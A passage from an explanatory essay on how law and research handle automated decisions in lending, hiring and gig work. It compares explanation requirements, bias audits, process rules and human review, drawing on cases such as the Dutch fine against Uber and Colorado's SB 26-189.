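Her largest shortfall is in credit history (20 points) when she is compared with all applicants, but in card debt (6 points) when she is compared with those who just passed. A letter that gives one reason could therefore cite either and satisfy the rule.

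Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for neural networks that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors an applicant can understand, so that several measures of past borrowing become "credit history". It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, divides the difference in score among the factors as SHAP does, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

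The procedure implies its own measure of faithfulness, although the bank did not present it as one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing the top *k* factors is the same as choosing the notice *N* with the highest value of

Corr( s(x) − s(x∖D), |N ∩ D| / k )

Here s(x) is how strongly the model's output favors refusing the applicant, and *D* is a randomly chosen group of factors. s(x∖D) is the same quantity after the factors in *D* are set to their reference values, and |N ∩ D| / k is the share of the notice's reasons that belong to *D*. Corr is the correlation over many such groups, with the groups weighted as they are for Shapley values. A notice scores well if the output moves away from refusal most when the replaced factors include those listed in the notice.

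The choice of reference profile matters here, as it does for the scorecard. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off, because the notice should help applicants see where they fell short of approval. The bank's procedure allows such a profile. Shanklin and colleagues find less support in the rules for the procedure's method of dividing joint effects, which can leave out the factor whose correction would help the applicant most.

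In 2022 the CFPB confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons in these notices. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but the underlying requirement remains. In 2026 it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the harm was unintended. The test addressed patterns that a refused applicant cannot see from her own notice, such as a model turning down an unusual number of people like her. Regulation B still prohibits treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

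### Whether anyone checks the reasons

European and US law both in effect require explanations to be faithful. European companies must describe what they "actually applied", and US lenders must name factors "actually considered or scored". But neither standard specifies how to measure faithfulness or how close the match must be. Researchers' measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a lender that wants to comply still has to choose among them.

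The question of checking explanations came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where the judgment's official heading includes "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided". The customer could notice that a good score did not fit with a refusal, but to find out whether an explanation matched the model, she would have needed the model or someone with access to it. A regulator or court that receives a company's trade secrets could run such a test, but the CJEU gave it a different job, deciding what the customer may see.

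A counterfactual would be the easiest explanation to test, because an official would only have to run the lender's model once with the changed figure. But the CJEU suggested counterfactuals without requiring them, and US lenders don't have to provide them.

### Process rules that have not started

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems as well as how they use them. It classes AI for credit scoring, recruitment and several other purposes as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life (Article 9), examine their data for gaps and likely biases (Article 10), keep technical documentation (Article 11) and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). For most high-risk uses, including credit, developers assess their own compliance.

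Two other articles cover review and explanation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and mentions automation bias. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the AI's output. It could therefore help an applicant whose lender has an officer approve every refusal.

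The EU has postponed the requirements for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to a National Law Review article on human oversight. There is therefore no record yet of whether the Act prevents bad decisions. From December 2027, public bodies and certain other organisations must also assess how their systems affect people's fundamental rights. The AP is running a pilot to help them prepare, according to HCC's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*.

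Early experience with Dutch registers of algorithms suggests that such a record can understate the number of AI systems in use. In March 2026, ANP's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP* reported the view of the AP, the Dutch data protection authority, that some organisations were registering AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which are subject to looser rules. Joost van der Burgt, who leads the AP's supervision of AI, said this might be unintentional, or the organisations might be trying not to attract attention.

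### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has imposed a process requirement since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

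For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, each from fewer than 5% of the employers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer for which the investigators found no audit or notice may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law.

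Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been relatively unbiased, but employers could also keep bad results private by deciding that the law did not cover their tool. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied on complaints to start investigations but had received only two about such tools. Candidates who do not know that a tool screened their application are unlikely to complain that the tool was not audited.

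### Uber's automated suspensions

The largest fine for automated decisions concerned work rather than credit: in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports the AP's finding that Uber blocked drivers' accounts with no human involvement. Uber blocked accounts temporarily if it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently if customer ratings were low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The AP also faulted Uber for telling drivers too little about these decisions, which Uber made between 2018 and 2022, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026).

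Uber has appealed and disputes the facts. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also says that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The AP has not given a total number of affected drivers. When the fine became public, neither side had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

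The size of the fine is a poor measure of the harm to drivers. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the AP imposed about 46% of the maximum. A small company would have received a far smaller fine for the same breach, however many drivers lost income.

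If the AP's findings stand, they will establish that no person checked these decisions, but not how many of the suspensions were wrong or how many a reviewer would have reversed. Experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect many reversals. A reviewer who sees only the fraud flag and a list of trips may agree with the software nearly every time.

The AP requires human intervention to be effective and capable of changing the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. That effectiveness could be hard to prove. Lawyers warn that reviewers who never depart from the system's recommendations may look like rubber stamps. But if the system is very accurate, reviewers should rarely overrule it. A regulator could learn more by giving reviewers some cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

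The case also shows that enforcement can be slow to reach the people affected. The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. The AP issued its decision six years later, about four years after the conduct it covered had ended. Uber has since changed its practices, which should help current drivers. The fine does not compensate those who lost income, but a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action for them.

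Smaller companies may be breaking the same rule without knowing it. In October 2026 the AP reported on a check of 29 Dutch debt collection agencies. The agencies use AI to estimate whether people can pay and to search for information about them, including on social media. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) states that some agencies were making fully automated decisions of a kind the law prohibits, but ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports only that the AP saw a real chance of this. The agencies' trade association said it could not judge whether the sample was typical of its members.

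Britain has loosened its version of the rule. A 2025 act lets companies rely on their own legitimate interests to justify more automated decisions, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. Companies must still tell people about the decisions and offer a way to contest them, including human review. A British lender could therefore let its network refuse our applicant without an officer, as long as she could ask for an officer to review the refusal afterwards.

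### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law built around process requirements and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the first version in May 2024 but asked the legislature to revise it. After repeated deadlock, a working group that Polis convened in late 2025 proposed a new framework. Legislators introduced it as SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, whereas the 2024 act would have taken effect on 30 June 2026.

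National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes what changed:

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | None, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | A formal programme | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
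| Discovery of discrimination | Notify the attorney general | No notification required |
| Developers | Wider duties, including reasonable care | Document training data, known limits and harmful uses, and explain how to review outputs |

Under the new law, organisations must announce their use of a covered system in advance. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain-language disclosure. On request, it must tell them how to see and correct the data it used, and offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

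The 2024 act had already provided for reasons, correction of data and appeals, alongside its process requirements. The legislature removed most of the process requirements and kept a revised version of the other safeguards.

Its definition of meaningful review is unusually detailed. The reviewer must:

1. have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
2. consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
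3. have training for the task;
4. not default to the system's output; and
5. have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and principal factors.

The second condition fits the evidence from Allegheny County, where child-welfare workers could open the original records. The fourth condition is hard to enforce, because people can defer to a machine without realising it.

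The disclosure may explain less than a US credit notice does. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) describes it as covering the adverse decision and the tool's role in it. An employer might satisfy this by stating that software ranked the applications and that the candidate ranked too low, without telling her why she ranked low. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires.

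An employer may also be able to decline to reconsider a candidate once it has filled the job. The law does not cover software that only summarises an application for a person, without producing a score or recommendation that affects the outcome, although a summary can omit the fact that would have got someone hired. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations usually have 60 days to correct a violation before they face a penalty.

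Colorado may lose a way to catch bias like that of the hiring model that marked down candidates with braids. An impact assessment could have compared candidates' scores by ethnicity before the company used the model. Under SB 26-189, a rejected candidate could ask for a review, but she would see only her own result. According to the second National Law Review article, the records the new law generates should make patterns across decisions easier to spot. That is plausible, but someone has to combine those records, whereas an impact assessment would have started with the whole group.

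The same article advises employers to consider a bias audit anyway, possibly under legal privilege, which would keep the results confidential. Some companies may therefore keep testing their systems in private. The 2024 act never took effect, so Colorado will have no results from it to compare with those of the new law.

### Complaints that nobody makes

Rights to explanation and review depend on people using them. In April 2025 the AP surveyed 1,480 Dutch adults (PPC Land, 2026). Of these, 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, but 37% did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. The survey also listed an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", which 37% believed was real, so some people who appeared to know about human intervention may have been guessing. The respondents came from a volunteer panel, and only 15% of those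 invited completed the survey, so the general public could know even less.

About 19% of respondents, or roughly 280 people, had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation could not explain. Of these people, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the AP, and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could. The survey suggests that people report only about one in twenty of these cases to a regulator, but it did not establish how many of the decisions involved software.

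Court cases are rarer still, and the people who bring them are unusual. The Austrian customer pursued a €10 contract to the EU's highest court, and a human rights organisation supported the French drivers. Their cases can establish what the law requires, and may change how other companies behave, but they can't show how often automated decisions go wrong. Likewise, the fact that there were only two complaints in New York is very weak evidence that the city's hiring tools are fair.

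A better measure of protection would be the share of all refusals, contested or not, that were wrong, estimated by checking a random sample against the full records. An organisation could then compare that estimate with the number of errors its explanations and reviewers had caught.

Many people don't suspect that software was involved. The survey described a man who had waited years for social housing and had never been invited to a viewing, although his peers had. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a probable cause. The story was based on a real applicant, Jason, who discovered through a request for his data that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage.

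## Arguments over which safeguard to require

Jason's data request exposed an error in the income recorded in his file, but it could not have shown him whether the software ranked one ethnic group below another. A test for ethnic bias would probably have missed the error in his income. People who argue for different safeguards are often concerned about different errors. They also disagree about what an organisation owes to someone it turns down, and error rates alone cannot settle that disagreement.

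### What a refused applicant is owed

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people act. They want organisations to give counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not, even when a person also took part in it. This goes further than EU law requires. They also present the proposal as a compromise, since a company can say what would have changed a decision without revealing its model.

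Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to such information. The argument has four steps:

1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their interests to decision-makers and to adapt to the rules.
2. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot choose to avoid.
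3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.

Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to both a causal explanation of how the rules produced the decision and a normative explanation of what justifies the rules. A counterfactual gives at most the first. If our applicant learns that 26 months of history would have got her the loan, she can comply with the rule, but she can't argue against it because she doesn't know why the lender thinks it fair. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, that the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. On that view, an organisation with such power owes reasons to everyone, including people it has never refused.

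Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations these arguments require. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead, as a better way to get the benefits people hoped explanations would bring.

Another objection is that explanations take time and effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They find that society usually demands an explanation only when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. They add that weaker grounds for suspicion may be enough if the harm is serious.

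The comparison with the doctor fits software poorly, because most of the cost is in designing a system that can produce explanations, and each further explanation costs little. Requiring suspicion first would also be hard on our applicant. If the lender's software has dropped her joint account, she has no reason to find the refusal suspicious until she reads in the letter that she has 14 months of history.

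### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, share the aim of giving people real reasons but argue that the usual software fails to do so. They mainly criticise LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near a single case, and extend the criticism to SHAP.

In one hypothetical example, a law school selects students by university grades and an entrance test. On 150 invented applicants, a straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network, whose boundary between acceptance and rejection is curved, but explains its decisions with a straight line that fits the curve well for average applicants. For someone with a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0. The network requires about 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the explanation could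 be rejected again.

LIME would fit a separate line for this applicant. Babic and Cohen think that makes things worse, because two rejected applicants who compared letters might each find that the other's rule would have admitted them. They compare the software to a court clerk who is asked by a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone released that morning had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that the lack of one was the reason. That pattern may have nothing to do with how the judge made the decisions.

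The charge of inconsistency seems too strong. A curve has different slopes in different places, so two straight lines can each be accurate near their own applicant. The letters are misleading if they don't state how far each line applies, as with the applicant with 175. The clerk comparison also fits some methods better than others. A clerk can only observe the judge's decisions, but a lender can change one input and run its network again. If the lender has confirmed this way that 26 months would reverse the refusal, that statement is true of the model, although the lender may have chosen it over a more revealing one.

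The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, does not think a lender must give its actual reason. She argues that people want a decision to be justified, so the lender may cite any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score. Courts already work somewhat like this, since an appeal judge examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons support the ruling and does not investigate private motives.

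Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap between them has grown too large. Either reason would be acceptable. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the follower won't expect the leader to slow down, and the planes may collide. Our applicant has the same problem if the lender cites her card debt when her credit history decided the case, because she might pay off the £1,900 and be refused again.

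A legitimate reason can also hide an illegitimate one. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who cites lack of remorse to justify harsher sentences only when the defendant is Black. Each ruling looks acceptable by itself. Hadfield's standard could still suit a court that only has to decide whether a refusal is defensible, but it doesn't help someone planning a new application.

### Whether machines face a double standard

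People's own explanations are often unreliable too. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a talk in Sydney by Peter Norvig, then Google's research director. Norvig said psychologists had found that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that it may not be the true one. A second system trained to explain the first would also produce explanations after the decision, and they too may not be true. Norvig argued that a rejected loan applicant who is told he had too little collateral cannot tell whether the real reason was his skin colour, but that a bias may show up across many decisions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likewise argued for regulating AI systems by how well they perform.

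Zerilli and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators set an unrealistically high standard for machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, without describing what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that automated decisions need no deeper justification than that.

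Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who favour similar standards for people and AI for now, note that a person can usually give reasons for a decision afterwards, although memory and social pressure may distort them. Software can do so only if its designers arranged to store the necessary information, but it can then repeat the decision exactly. A lender can also rerun its network with one figure changed and everything else the same, which it cannot do with a loan officer, so it may be fair to ask more of the network.

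Babic and Cohen base a similar argument on the principle that "ought implies can". The law cannot require judges to report their true motives, because people often don't know their own. That excuse does not apply to a simple model, because anyone can read its rule and see the reasons for its decisions. Their argument works less well for a large neural network, since researchers can rerun the network but still understand only part of what happens inside it.

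Norvig's proposal also leaves out the individual. An applicant whose joint account is missing gains nothing from learning that the lender treats men and women alike. Norvig still said it was good to have explanations along with checks on the outputs.

### What reasons do in law

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask what lawmakers hoped to gain when they extended the duty to give reasons from people to software. They identify four functions of reasons in law and argue that explanations for the people affected serve only the last of them well:

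1. **Better decisions.** Someone who must give reasons tends to decide more slowly and carefully. A network calculates the same score whether or not anyone will ask about it.
2. **Due process.** Reasons help people prepare a challenge. Explanation software often produces only clues, which may need an expert to interpret, and the organisation supplying them may not want the challenge to succeed.
3. **Respect.** Giving reasons treats the other person as someone who can judge them. It is doubtful whether a machine can show this respect.
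4. **Authority.** Reasons make decisions easier to accept. Software can do this too, even when a decision is wrong.

They consider the fourth function dangerous because a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust a system more than it deserves, as happened in some of the experiments with empty or false explanations. They cite a 2017 survey of the field showing that research on making explanations trusted or persuasive had grown sharply, while research on showing how systems work had levelled off or declined.

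The first objection does not account for the people who choose the model. A lender that has to explain its refusals has a motive to leave out inputs it would be embarrassed to name. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that designers may feel this pressure but expect it to be weak. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the same effect as a drawback, because staff may choose an option that is easier to defend over the most accurate one. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

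The second objection is strongest for heat maps and charts of feature importance, which confuse many people. It is weaker for a sentence about 26 months of credit history, which people can understand without an expert. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet offer an alternative, so their argument gives a regulator reasons to distrust explanations but little guidance on what to require instead.

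### Replacing the network with a readable model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) wants organisations to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. As Babic and Cohen describe the argument, a separate explanation that always matched the network would do the same job, so the lender could use it instead. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong about some applicants. A scorecard avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation.

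The main dispute is over accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues, whom Babic and Cohen cite, point out that interpretable models are only some of the possible models. The best interpretable model therefore can't be more accurate than the best model overall, and it may be less accurate.

Rudin replies that in practice the two are often about equally good. On data from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules predicted reoffending about as accurately as the proprietary tool COMPAS. Rudin also argues that for many tasks a large number of different models perform almost equally well, and that such a large group probably includes one that people can read. Finding that model may take more work than training a neural network.

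These positions are compatible, because Dziugaite's argument allows for a tie and Rudin predicts that ties are common. The Florida result shows that three rules can match COMPAS, but a better opaque model might beat both. Rudin's case is strongest for data made up of meaningful facts, such as a loan application with 20 entries, and weaker for images, where the inputs are millions of pixels.

A small loss of accuracy can affect many people. In the law school example, the straight-line rule was wrong for 6% of applicants and the network for 4%. At those error rates, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 2,000 more mistakes with the readable rule. The people harmed by those mistakes would know what the rule was, but that might not console them.

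Babic and Cohen propose that organisations use an interpretable model unless they have evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. They reject a general ban on opaque models, partly because it could hold back useful technology while researchers are still learning which models work best. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, however, they would accept a less accurate model so that people could see the real reasons for a decision. Accepting less accuracy is easier to defend for criminal sentences, which a defendant can contest, than for organs, where a worse choice of patient could lead to a death.

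### Checking the system instead of the single decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanations with two other ways of holding a system to account, mathematical guarantees and statistical evidence:

| Method | Where it works well | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | Tasks that people can define completely, such as encryption or a fair lottery | Most real decisions, which nobody can define so precisely |
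| Statistical evidence | Tasks with outcomes that people can define and count, if they can wait for some bad ones to occur | Tasks whose aims nobody can fully state in advance |
| Explanation | Tasks with unclear aims or possibly wrong inputs | Cases where other forms of accountability are not possible |

Lending has elements of all three. A lender can build a model whose score provably never falls as income rises, and it can count how many borrowers default. But it has no complete definition of a fair refusal and can't foresee every mistake in an applicant's file.

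Cobbe and colleagues base their case for process requirements on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies and imposes no general duty to give reasons. Courts mainly examine how an official reached a decision, including whether they considered all the relevant information and ignored everything irrelevant. The records Cobbe and colleagues propose would let a court or regulator ask similar questions about automated decisions, including those in the private sector. They would cover why the organisation bought the system, who chose its inputs and training data, what the system received and produced in each case, and what happened afterwards.

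They also object to making individuals responsible for policing the models used to assess them. Most people have little interest in machine learning and often have no real choice about whether they are assessed this way. A regulator can examine thousands of decisions and demand documents that an applicant would never see.

Process requirements can turn into paperwork. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) fear that explanation requirements could become a "box-ticking" exercise as legal thresholds replace scientific standards. Process requirements seem at least as vulnerable. A lender could write an impact assessment that nobody reads, or commission an audit and keep the results private, as employers in New York may have done. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can bury the important facts, and that records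 achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them. A rule that limits the difference in error rates between groups is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one that only requires assessing it.

Another objection is that process requirements give the refused applicant nothing. Cobbe and colleagues say their records are not necessarily for the people affected. However, a log of the data used in our applicant's case would show that the network received 14 months of history, and this would help her if a court or regulator looked at the log. She would still need grounds to ask them to look, and the explanation in her letter may be the only grounds she has.

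### A person to hear the case

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the ability to contest important decisions as a way to uphold human dignity and autonomy. A lender that gives a loan applicant no chance to argue for her own view of the facts treats her only as a set of data. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask whether a machine can acknowledge human agency, and anyone who doubts that it can has a reason to want a person to hear the challenge.

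This argument does not depend on reviewers making decisions more accurate. A defendant in court is entitled to speak even if what they say rarely changes the verdict. Evidence that reviewers miss errors therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that human review can cause harm. A reviewer who overturns a sound loan refusal may leave the borrower with a debt she cannot repay.

Dignity seems to require a hearing for people who ask for one, with a reviewer who listens and can change the result. If an officer approves a refusal before the letter goes out, a person has taken part, but nobody has heard the applicant. A hearing with a reviewer who cannot change the result may even do harm if, as Green argues, the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable.

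In practice, appeals often fall short of this. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against decisions by a platform's moderators or software. Many had difficulties, such as finding no instructions for appealing or getting no reply. Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 responses to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The respondents disagreed about what contestability means but agreed that it should protect individuals, and they expected it to involve the same processes as challenges to human decisions.

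### Four faults behind one refusal

Suppose that our applicant's refusal resulted from one of these faults:

- **A wrong entry.** The lender's software dropped her joint account, so ten years of credit history became 14 months.
- **A proxy.** The network combines short history, house moves and a new phone contract into a signal that tracks ethnicity, and lowers her score because of it.
- **A stale model.** The lender trained the network when people who moved often were more likely to default. Rents have since risen, and many reliable tenants now move often.
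- **An unusual applicant.** She has signed a contract for a job that will pay £40,000 from next month, but the form asks only about her present salary of £31,000.

| Fault | Explanation requirement | Process requirement | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | Likely to catch it if the letter states the figure, because she knows it is wrong | May catch a software fault that affects many files, but probably not a single typing error | Can catch it if the reviewer opens the original records or she sends proof |
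| Proxy for ethnicity | Unlikely to catch it, because each stated reason looks ordinary | Can catch it if the lender compares results across ethnic groups | Unlikely to catch it, because the reviewer sees one plausible refusal at a time |
| Stale model | Unlikely to catch it, because a faithful explanation describes the old rule accurately | Can catch it if the lender keeps comparing predictions with repayments | Might catch it if an experienced officer notices the change |
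| Unusual applicant | Can show her that income matters, but cannot add the contract to her application | Unlikely to catch it, because one case hardly affects the overall results | Can catch it if the reviewer may consider evidence that is not on the form |

The kind of explanation matters when the entry is wrong. Lyons and colleagues describe a distinction between recourse, which tells people how to get a different result and assumes the decision was correct, and an appeal, which can correct faulty data. Advice to wait until she has 26 months of history is recourse. It would describe the model accurately, but she might wait a year to reach a figure she passed long ago. The letter also needs to state that the lender counted only 14 months.

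Finding the proxy requires data about many people. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups who are otherwise alike, and approves 700 from one group and 550 from the other. At the first group's rate, it would have approved 150 more people from the second. The comparison reveals the problem but does not show which 150 of the 450 people refused in the second group should have got a loan. This test needs data on ethnicity, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law should let developers collect it but restrict its use to checking the system.

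The lender can look for the stale rule by comparing the network's predictions with how borrowers actually repay. If the network predicted that 90% of approved borrowers who had moved often would repay, and 96% did, it probably underestimates how likely people like them are to repay. This check works only if the lender approved enough of these borrowers. A loan officer may not notice the problem, because someone who learned the job when the old rule was true may still believe it.

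A scorecard would make some of these faults easier to see, but would not remove them. It would still count 14 months if the joint account were missing. House moves could still act as a proxy, although anyone could see how many points they took off. A scorecard also goes out of date, just as a network does.

The safeguards depend on each other in the case of the new job. A letter stating that £36,000 would have been enough would prompt her to send the contract, which she might not otherwise think to mention. An officer could then consider it, if the lender's rules allow officers to look beyond the form.
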